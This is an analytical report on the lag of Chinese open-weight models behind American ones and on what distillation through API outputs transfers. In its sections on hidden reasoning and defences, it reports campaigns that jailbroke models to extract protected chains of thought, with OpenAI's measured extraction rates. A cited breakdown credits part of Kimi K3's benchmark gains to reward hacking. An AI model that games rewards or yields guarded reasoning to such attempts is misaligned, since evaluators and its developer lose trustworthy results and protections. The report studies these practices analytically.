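| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later |

The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026). He uses the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis scale that allows comparisons between models released years apart. He counts the days between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. This method gives the lowest figure. By this count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November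 2026.

Those figures suggest that the gap was narrowing, as does other evidence from the first half of 2026. AISI measured a gap in hacking skills of six to 10 months through most of 2025, and later found a gap of four to seven months. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, although it changed some of its tests in between.

By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The extra 29 days are the time since its release. A gap measured this way is shortest on the day a Chinese model appears, then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. Estimates made just after a big Chinese release, like most of those in July, therefore show the lead at its smallest.

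But American models have also improved. Fable 5.2 scores 368 on Raschka's scale, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro's 337. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is 14 points below K3.1 Pro, and Raschka puts those two about three months apart. At that rate, 31 points would take between six and seven months. This estimate is crude because progress comes in jumps, but it suggests that Chinese developers may need half a year to reach today's American level, even though they were only two months behind on the backward-looking measure in November.

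A lead of three to eight months fits most of the evidence for models on public sale at the end of 2026, and about six months is a reasonable single figure for general ability. The lead is close to zero for building web pages and probably near the upper end of that range for long, unfamiliar tasks. Counting unreleased models might add one to three months.

The lead has probably grown since early November, but one month is too short to tell a new trend from the usual wait for the next Chinese release. If Moonshot releases a model as good as Fable 5.2 by May 2027, the gap will still be about six months. The Business Times reports that Moonshot would expect to wait a year or more between major releases if it lost its overseas computing power. If both happen, the gap will almost certainly be wider by May 2027.

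## Which parts of the lead pass through model outputs and which do not

Kimi K3 was almost level with the best American models at building web pages but months behind on long, unfamiliar tasks. One possible reason is that training on answers bought through an API improves some abilities much more than others. CNAS sees a similar pattern across Chinese models, which come closest to American ones on tests of science, mathematics and software and lag on abstract puzzles. But CNAS points out that developers with limited resources would work first on the skills that earn money, so test scores can't show which explanation is right. Looking at how a model acquires each ability, and how much of that process a customer can see, is more helpful.

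### Skills that answers teach well

Worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming are among the easiest things to copy, because the buyer can often check them and discard the wrong ones before training. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate its own R1, using 800,000 examples and no reinforcement learning afterwards. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, not far below R1's 79.8%. The one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, three times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, the training examples included R1's full reasoning, and buyers of American models' answers usually can't see the reasoning behind them.

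The buyer also has to ask good questions. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) enlarged a collection of R1's answers in steps from 36,000 to 2.2 million and trained a small model on each version. Collecting more answers to the same questions helped, but adding new questions seemed to help more.

Style and working habits need far fewer examples. DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand samples of readable, conversational reasoning. After that step alone, the model scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, while R1-Zero, a related model trained without them, scored 46.6%.

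Tool use is similar. A model that repairs software has to learn to open the right file, write commands in the correct format, and run the tests before it reports success. A record of a stronger model doing this shows all these steps. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of how to train agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), found that imitation mainly teaches the interface, the format and the basic actions. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, which draws on conversations in Beijing, followers should catch up fastest in areas like tool use, formatting and following instructions, and more slowly where progress depends on new pre-training methods.

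### Tasks, clean data and grades

CNAS lists four uses for a stronger model's outputs: synthetic data, chains of thought, data cleaning and reward modelling. Only some of these involve imitating answers.

A developer makes synthetic data by asking the stronger model to invent both tasks and solutions. The developer might request a thousand accounting programs, each with a different hidden error, and use them at any stage of training. Anthropic says some campaigns it detected aimed to produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the follower's model practises on the tasks and works out its own solutions.

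In data cleaning, a stronger model filters material the developer already has. The model being trained may never see any text the stronger model wrote, but it learns from better-selected data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert describes most distillation as fairly harmless processing of this kind. Many models can do this work, though one is usually best. A company that lost access to Claude could therefore switch to another model for much of it, including an open-weight one.

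Reward modelling is the grading of a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude to grade a live training run, because DeepSeek spread its requests over so many accounts, and 150,000 exchanges would allow only small experiments. A developer could get around the problem of using many accounts by collecting grades in advance and training its own grader on them.

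It isn't clear how well models can grade very long tasks. CNAS expects the effect of using American models as graders to be quite different for problems that take 10 million tokens to solve than for problems that take 10,000. DeepSeek's researchers found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a known correct one, but they had much less success with open-ended writing, which has no single correct answer.

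### Reasoning that companies hide

Chains of thought are the remaining item on CNAS's list, and the one that American companies try hardest to protect. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start. Google showed Gemini's reasoning at first and then hid it, and Lambert thinks it probably did so because it feared distillation.

Hiding the reasoning removes some of the most useful training material. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number, and a student model that sees only that number learns almost nothing about how to find it. A short written solution is better, but it usually leaves out the failed approaches and the point where the solver noticed a mistake. DeepSeek's researchers argue that such omissions make even human solutions poor examples for learning to reason.

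Followers can recover part of what is missing. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In an April memo quoted by Lawfare, the White House accused foreign entities of jailbreaking models, or getting around their restrictions, to expose proprietary information. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at chains of thought. By Lambert's counting method, that is 1 to 2.5 billion tokens, or up to two fifths of the estimated amount DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

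A developer can also start from a short expert solution and have a model fill in the steps. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) uses an approach like this for very hard problems. But an explanation written by a model that already knows the answer may skip the search that led to it, so it is probably less useful than the original reasoning.

Hiding a model's reasoning also protects only what is new. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read its reasoning, and Lambert notes that there are now plenty of places to learn mathematics from. Hiding reasoning therefore matters most for problems that only the latest closed models can solve.

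### Long tasks and proof that something is possible

The American agencies' September advisory warned that competitors could gain agentic abilities as well as reasoning and coding, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A customer can record much of an agent's work because the agent often acts on the customer's own files and software. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax both sought this kind of material, including examples of tool use and, in Moonshot's case, of operating a computer.

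Such records transfer only part of the ability to do long tasks, because they show only what the stronger model did in the situations it reached. If a student model copying Claude deletes the wrong file at step 40, a mistake Claude wouldn't have made, the examples may not show how to recover. The student needs practice with its own mistakes, and longer tasks give it more chances to reach situations the examples don't cover. In *ACLArena*, agents likewise made their main gains through reinforcement learning. But when the researchers skipped imitation before training on search tasks, the agents produced more badly formatted and unfinished responses.

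Seeing that something is possible, as with o1, can save a follower many failed projects, but the follower still has to find a method that works.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

People disagree most about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has produced many of the recent gains in reasoning and coding. Because a model in RLVR learns from its own attempts, sceptics think distillation matters less than others claim. They argue that copied answers help a model get started, but that the large gains come afterwards and don't depend on anyone else's model. Lambert makes part of this argument, saying that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning and that another model's attempts can't replace the model's own.

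R1-Zero is the sceptics' best evidence. DeepSeek took V3's base model and gave it no solutions to imitate. The model had to write out its reasoning and then an answer, and its reward depended on whether the answer was correct, regardless of how it reasoned. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training it also began to write longer reasoning, check its work and try alternative approaches. R1, which also went through several rounds of imitation training, scored only two points higher on that exam.

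R1-Zero would have made a poor product, though. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it wrote badly. On a test of editing code in several programming languages, it scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%.

It may also have benefited from American models. V3's pre-training data included web pages containing a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't add any on purpose. Mahmood told Congress that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1 and so couldn't have been trained on a reasoning model's chains of thought. After reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on the AIME, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. So a model can learn to reason by trial and error without a reasoning model's chains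 of thought, but this small one still got most of the problems wrong.

CNAS puts more weight on what happens before and around those attempts. Besides the head start from imitation, it points to stronger graders, which can reward a model for success on harder problems. The formula that DeepSeek used shows why the start matters. For each question the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the attempt more or less likely in proportion to

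$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the whole group. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same and the model has nothing to learn from that question.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the model gets a useful signal from 1.6% of its questions. If imitation first raises $p$ to 5%, that share rises to 56%. A developer without a teacher could also reach 56% by making about 820 attempts at each question instead of 16, which takes roughly 50 times as much compute, or could start with easier questions and work upwards. Buying answers reduces the number of chips needed at this stage, but the reduction shrinks once the model succeeds often enough to learn by itself.

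DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1 scored 72.6%. This supports CNAS, but only for a fairly small model with a much stronger teacher. R1-Zero, which was trained from V3's 671-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, performed almost as well as R1. The companies accused of distillation also train very large models, so R1-Zero is probably the better guide to what they could do without it.

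Liu and colleagues tested whether a head start lasts through reinforcement learning by giving the same training to two models that had imitated different amounts of R1's output. The model that started ahead also finished ahead, but its lead on the AIME fell from 6.6 points to 1.6. Both models had imitated R1, so the result measures the value of more imitation and provides little evidence about training without any. Imitation may even do harm. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that conventional supervised fine-tuning can limit the advanced reasoning that a model later develops, and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) questions the common assumption that a higher score before RLVR leads to a higher one after it.

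The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needs hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers, and enough compute. An API can help with the questions and the checking, but the follower has to run its own model's attempts at the questions on its own chips. For school mathematics, where a simple program can check the answer, the sceptics seem mostly right. CNAS has the stronger argument for newer skills, where the follower's model hardly ever succeeds and only a better model can judge the result. Most of the public experiments used mathematics and fairly small models, so they leave the argument about newer skills largely untested.

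On-policy distillation is a more powerful form of teaching that API customers can't buy. The student makes its own attempt, and the teacher gives its full list of probabilities at every token, which is far more informative than a single 0 or 1 at the end. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines these probabilities with a check of the final answer, and this beat ordinary on-policy distillation across eight mathematics tests. Anthropic could use a large Claude model to train a small one this way. A Chinese company could do it with an open-weight teacher such as K3, but not with Claude.

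### What stays with the leader

A student model trained on Claude's answers has its own weights and has learned to behave like Claude only on the kinds of question its developer asked. Its architecture can also be quite different, and the answers don't reveal how Anthropic designed Claude. But Chinese companies can get weights and architecture from one another. People in Beijing told AI Proem that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both build on DeepSeek's open releases, which would give their developers far more than any number of API answers.

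Training environments do not pass through model outputs either. An environment might be an imitation online shop in which a model practises handling refunds while a program checks whether each customer got the right amount. A customer of the finished model can see how well it handles refunds but has no access to the shop it practised in. American developers pay specialised companies to build environments and to collect work from experts. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, writes in Interconnected that China has no comparable industry, and that one team had tried local suppliers and found their data poor. He sees distillation as a quick substitute, especially for independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. ByteDance and Alibaba can also draw on data from their other businesses.

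Xu doesn't expect this weakness to last. Supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so Chinese suppliers should appear if developers will pay them. Some American training data may also reach China without passing through APIs. According to AI Proem's contacts, an American lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled data and get one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese companies could then allegedly buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. The contacts thought this worked better than distillation. These are anecdotes, but if they are accurate, Chinese companies would still have a useful source of training data after the APIs were closed.

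Customers can observe how fast a model responds and what it costs, but not the software that spreads it across thousands of chips or what its engineers have learned from failures. DeepSeek's supplement describes two promising methods that the company tried and gave up, one for grading each step of the reasoning and one for searching through possible solutions as a chess program does. Another developer could save months by reading about such failures, but would not learn about them from the finished model's answers. This kind of knowledge spreads when companies publish it or when engineers change jobs.

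Selling model outputs doesn't transfer the leader's chips or revenue to the buyer. The buyer uses the seller's compute only while the model answers a query, and the fee adds slightly to the leader's income.

Models that a company never releases are safer from copying, but not completely protected. Lambert says that frontier companies use internal models to generate training data for the ones they sell, so a rival that copies a model on sale may pick up some of the internal model's ability. He also recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because the company had distilled it so well from versions of Opus. A distilled model can therefore surpass the model it was trained from, at least when its developer has good data and releases new versions quickly.

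The table sets out what a follower can get from outputs and what it has to find elsewhere.

| Component of the lead | Route through outputs | How completely it passes | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions in mathematics, science and code | Imitation of checked answers | Largely | Good questions and a strong base model |
| Style, formats and basic tool use | Imitation of a few thousand examples | Almost fully | A decision about how the model should behave |
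| Clean data and practice tasks | The stronger model writes or filters them | Largely, and other models can do much of the work | Raw data and a way to test the results |
| Judgment of quality | Grades used as rewards | Well for short answers, uncertain for very long tasks | Its own model's attempts and the chips to make them |
| Hidden reasoning | Reconstruction from answers or summaries | In part | The missing search and corrections |
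| Long agentic work | Records of the agent's actions | In part | Practice at recovering from its own mistakes |
| Knowledge that something is possible | Use or public demonstration | The goal but not the method | The method |
| Weights and architecture | None | Not at all | Its own design, or an open-weight model |
| Training environments | None, though a model can help write tasks | Very little | Engineers and suppliers to build them |
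| Serving systems and engineers' skill | None | Not at all | Experience, recruitment and published research |
| Chips and revenue | None beyond the compute used for each answer | Not at all | Its own hardware and customers |
| Unreleased models | Released models trained on their outputs | A little, at second hand | Its own research, or patience until the release |

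## How much of the rivals' progress depends on leakage

Nobody has directly measured how many months rivals gain by copying abilities through APIs, and opinions differ widely. The American agencies' September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of Chinese model development, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, doubts that it is a crucial factor even in post-training, where it should help most. The available numbers suggest a gain of roughly two to six months, but they are weak enough that the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

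### A tenfold gap in computing power

Epoch AI found that OpenAI's advantage over MiniMax and Zhipu AI in spending on compute is even larger than Anthropic's, which is tenfold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. China's share of the chips sold since 2022 is about 10%, so OpenAI was using roughly as much compute as all of China had at home.

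The gap in compute for research is probably smaller than the gap in total spending. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand point out that Chinese developers don't have to serve a billion ChatGPT users, so they can use a larger share of their chips to build models.

Individual models can differ in training compute by as much as the companies' budgets do. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about $4\times10^{24}$ operations and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. R1 still came close to o1 on several tests. But the figure for o1 is very speculative, and R1's developers had advantages besides any copied answers, such as knowing that a reasoning model was possible.

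### How much compute distillation saves

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI tries to estimate how much less compute a developer needs if it can learn from a stronger model. The essay's most detailed evidence comes from the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The tests are the AIME exam, a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

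| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The result depends heavily on the test. The 7B model has a fifth of R1's active parameters and scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH, but only about 69% as high on the other two tests. Epoch AI also compared the distilled models with ordinary ones that reach the same scores. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Distillation can therefore save a developer a lot of compute on one narrow skill, but it saves less when the model has to be good at many things.

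(Epoch AI's notes say that the Qwen models learned from R1's full list of probabilities. DeepSeek's own paper describes ordinary training on R1's text, reasoning included.)

Epoch AI looked at Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for evidence on a broader range of skills. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

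From this evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. The estimate has to be vague because distillation saves tokens in one example and parameters in another. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so reducing either one reduces the compute for a training run by the same factor. But MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, and buying answers doesn't replace most of those experiments.

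These savings also don't measure the value of leakage. R1 is a Chinese model with open weights, so the Qwen results show how much one Chinese model can learn from another. If Chinese developers lost access to Claude, they could still train on R1's successors. The value of leakage is only the extra improvement they get from training on an American model instead of the best open one.

That extra improvement may be small in familiar subjects. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. He and Brand add that the best open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, because researchers, for reasons nobody knows, haven't made a better one with stronger teachers. An American teacher should matter more in a field where only American models are good. Lambert's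 example is CritPt, a set of physics problems on which American companies are far ahead. A few answers from one of their models could give a Chinese developer a start that no open model can provide.

### How much text the campaigns collected

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, added up Anthropic's accusations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The total was at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP warns that these are one company's allegations and that the counts are lower bounds.

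Lambert estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He had mainly MiniMax and Moonshot in mind, but the table applies the same assumption to all four companies.

| Company | Claude exchanges alleged | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 |
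| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 |

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models, and the Allen Institute used 20 billion for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. Lambert thinks a dataset ten times larger than Olmo 3's would be very reasonable. MiniMax and Alibaba could have built one that size from Claude's answers alone, even after discarding many of them.

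The amount of useful text may be much smaller, though. An agent working on a long task usually resends the same files and earlier messages with each request, so if Anthropic counted each request as an exchange, much of this text is repetition. DeepSeek's total is probably too high for another reason, since asking Claude to grade an answer shouldn't take 10,000 tokens.

The campaigns would have been worth their cost even if they improved the companies' models only slightly. CNAS argues that they must have been worthwhile, because otherwise these companies would have made "a remarkable strategic error", but that doesn't show that they helped much. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, a little less than the leading American models cost. At those prices, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between $450,000 and $6 million, a small sum for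 a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot would clearly run such a campaign "even if it helped only a little".

### Converting savings into months

Treating better training methods as extra compute helps convert a reduction in compute into months of progress. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, a company can do as much as if it had twice as many chips. Researchers call the combined effect of better methods and more chips "effective compute".

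Suppose the leader's effective compute grows $G$-fold each year, and distillation makes the follower's compute go $k$ times further. The saving is worth as much time as the leader takes to grow by a factor of $k$. If that time is $T$ years, then $G^T=k$, so

$$T=\frac{\ln k}{\ln G}.$$

A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is $\ln 10/\ln G$ years behind, or 12 months if $G$ is 10. A threefold saving from distillation would then shorten the lag by 5.7 months, to 6.3 months.

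A current value for $G$ has to combine progress in methods with growth in compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI guesses that better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Multiplying the two central figures gives a $G$ of 50.

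Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that methods improve about three- to fourfold a year, including Amodei's guess of four. With fivefold growth in compute, a fourfold improvement in methods gives a $G$ of 20. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. Its savings figures are illustrative, and the first two rows leave out growth in compute.

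| $G$ | Yearly growth from methods and from compute | Months behind with a tenth of the compute | Months behind after a threefold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 1 | 19.9 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 10 × 1 | 12.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 4 × 5 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 10 × 5 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 50 × 5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

If $G$ is between 20 and 50, a threefold saving is worth about three and a half to four and a half months. If "several times" could mean anything from twofold to fivefold, the range is two to six and a half months. When progress is faster, the same saving is worth fewer months, but models also improve more in each month.

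*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an even higher estimate, with the compute needed to match an existing capability falling 16- to 60-fold a year. This is the right kind of estimate for a follower, but it is based on the models that reached each level with the least compute, and some of them probably did so through distillation. Using it here would therefore count part of the benefit of distillation twice.

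These estimates can't show whether distillation has shortened the lag of Chinese models, because a moderate error in $G$ is enough to hide the whole effect. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months since 2023. If $G$ is 50, a tenfold gap in compute would produce that lag without any distillation. If $G$ is 20, the same gap would put Chinese developers nine months behind without distillation and five months behind with it, and the measured lag falls between the two.

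They do cast doubt on some stronger claims. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind because each one copies the latest American release, and that the American lead would otherwise be far larger than seven months. But a follower whose compute is always a tenth of the leader's would also stay a steady number of months behind. Epoch AI weakly guesses that this happened, since the overall compute gap doesn't seem to have changed much.

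Chhabra claims that the American lead could have been 12 to 18 months instead of six to nine, which would make distillation worth six to nine months. If $G$ is between 20 and 50, distillation would have to make Chinese compute go about 4.5 to 19 times further to have that effect. The low end is compatible with Epoch AI's guess, but the high end would more than make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

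The conversion also assumes that the two sides have equally good methods and that all abilities improve at the same speed. Lambert doubts that anyone can easily express the benefit of distillation as a change in the time gap. In the podcast, he and Brand suggest that a Chinese developer might gain a few months in one domain by using answers from American models to start its own training there. The available evidence fits a saving of a few months in some skills and almost nothing in others at least as well as it fits an equal saving in all of them.

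### What Kimi K3 owes to Claude

K3 shows how difficult it is to divide up the credit for a single model. Shortly after Moonshot announced it, the independent researcher Gavin Leech guessed at the causes of its "outsized benchmark gains" and attributed 15% to distillation from Claude. Mowshowitz reproduces his breakdown:

| Cause | Share of the outsized gains |
|---|---|
| Tuning the model for benchmarks | 25% |
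| "Usemaxxing" and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and reward hacking | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New methods that Western companies didn't already have | 10% |
| Latent abilities that generalise to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Only three of the 15 points for distillation come from imitating Claude's outputs. Another five come from having frontier models grade Moonshot's own synthetic data, and seven from using them to choose the best of several answers. If Leech is right, companies that hide their models' reasoning to stop distillation would still leave rivals most of the benefit.

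The 15% is a share of K3's unusually good benchmark results, most of which Leech thinks don't reflect deeper ability, and not a share of everything K3 can do. Excluding benchmark tuning, shallow generalisation and cheating, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or about 43%. It is also unclear how unusual K3's performance was, because its preliminary score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. In *America First*, mtslive is unsure how confident Leech himself would be in the shares, and calls for a proper measure of how much each foreign model owes to American ones.

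Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier, while Mowshowitz's median guess for K3 as a whole was six months. Mowshowitz thinks the post-training is closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. If both figures are right, K3's better post-training reduced its overall lag by about two months, and distillation accounts for only part of that reduction. But both figures are informal guesses, and copied answers could also have improved the pre-training.

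Mowshowitz also thinks that Moonshot probably distilled K3 largely from Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 or GLM-5.2, because it came out too late, and the dates support him. Because of the Commerce Department's June order, Fable 5 was on public sale for a total of less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and most of K3's training must have been over by then. Earlier Claude models are more plausible sources. One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten, which is good evidence that it learned from Claude's text but doesn't show how much that improved it.

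Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. The business writer Ben Thompson argues the opposite, saying that Chinese companies can use the best American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert and Brand reply that a large run involves something like 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading them with Fable 5 would be extremely expensive and slow. Alibaba allegedly sent Claude 28.8 million requests in six weeks, so the number of requests alone doesn't rule out this kind of grading. But Anthropic said those requests targeted skills such as agentic reasoning and software engineering, and there is no public evidence that Alibaba used Claude to grade a whole training run.

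K3 was worse at hacking than at ordinary programming, as you would expect of a model that learned mostly from Claude, which refuses many hacking requests. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes suggested this explanation. But Z.AI allegedly distilled Claude too, and in CAISI's tests its model, GLM-5.2, was further behind overall than in hacking. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into cybersecurity, so K3's results are weak evidence that it depended on Claude.

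### Why nobody has run the experiment

Outsiders can't train the same Chinese model with and without answers copied from American models, because they have neither the model nor the data. CNAS adds that the copied answers are scattered across the records of several American companies, and that a full-scale training run could cost over $1 billion by 2027. The result might also be out of date by the time anyone published it, because developers keep finding new uses for other companies' models.

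Lambert and Brand describe a smaller experiment that keeps the base model and training stages the same, and compares training examples from the newest Claude with those from an open model two generations older. This would directly measure the advantage of an American teacher. They don't expect a Chinese company to publish such a comparison, because the company would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning. CNAS suggests running controlled tests with several methods and model sizes, even if the results don't carry over perfectly to the largest models.

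SCSP acknowledges that test scores alone can't show how much of the rivals' progress depends on leakage. Its approximate figures show the American lead on Epoch AI's index falling from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November 2025. The dated campaigns in the agencies' advisory all started in mid-2025 or later, except DeepSeek's, which began in late 2024. So most of the catching up came before most of the known campaigns, and the lead grew again as they began. But Chinese companies may have copied a lot before anyone was looking for it.

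Chinese companies have other sources of American help besides distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of American models as assistants. Lambert and Brand think the supply of chips obtained by getting around the export controls increased substantially in the six to nine months before K3. They also suspect that Chinese companies get more for their money, perhaps because catching up is cheaper than exploring. An estimate that attributes all unexplained Chinese progress to distillation will include the effects of these other factors.

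The restrictions of late 2026 provide little evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on leakage. In early December, Lambert and Brand still put Chinese models four to six months behind, their usual range. But the rule on chips for foreign data centres had been in force for only about two weeks, and developers had trained the current models before it. Chinese companies can also keep using answers they have already saved. And because they are losing chips and access to American models at the same time, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

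The best test in 2027 will be how quickly Chinese developers match skills that American models acquire after access becomes harder. They will have no saved answers for those skills and no good open model to learn from. If they take much longer than before to match them, while keeping up in mathematics and familiar kinds of programming, leakage probably contributed a lot to their earlier progress. A shortage of chips should slow progress in both areas, though it might slow the new skills more because they need more reinforcement learning. Researchers would also need to know how much access the Chinese companies had lost. Otherwise they could not tell a crackdown that failed to stop the copying from one that stopped it without slowing the companies' progress. Anthropic and OpenAI could help by publishing how much suspicious traffic they block each month.

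## Whether the leak can be closed and at what price

By late November 2026, American defences against copying had begun to delay Chinese models. The Business Times reported that Z.AI had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. The same safeguards slowed Moonshot, which then switched from distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to distilling Google's and Meta's, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. American companies can evidently make copying harder, but stopping it would take joint action by all of them and the government, and most of the available measures also burden honest customers.

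### What one company can do

A company can start by checking who its customers are. That stops Chinese developers from signing up under their own names, but resellers supply them with accounts in other names. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the campaigns it reported in February, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. CNAS found that one large reseller lists bans among its ordinary business expenses, so bans make copying more expensive but don't stop it. Stricter checks raise that expense, but they also require ordinary customers to hand over more personal information and may turn away small foreign firms that can't easily prove who they are.

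The company can also look for bulk collection, but this is difficult because so few customers do it. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million accounts, it would flag 95 distillers and about 10,000 innocent customers. It therefore helps to look for groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests with coordinated timing. But a university team testing whether a model gives consistent medical advice might also send thousands of nearly identical prompts, so stricter detection can obstruct research.

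Hiding a model's reasoning has become much more effective. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first active in early July, that tricked the company's models into revealing their protected reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November, sets out a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, as O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

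At the lower rate, a copier needs about 500 attempts for each success instead of two. A million attempts would still yield 2,000 pieces of reasoning, not far short of the few thousand samples that DeepSeek used to start R1's training. But a million attempts would be hard to hide. Real attackers may also do better or worse than OpenAI's testers. Rivals can still buy answers and use the model to grade their own models' work. If Gavin Leech's guess about Kimi K3 is right, grading and selecting answers helped Moonshot more than imitating Claude did.

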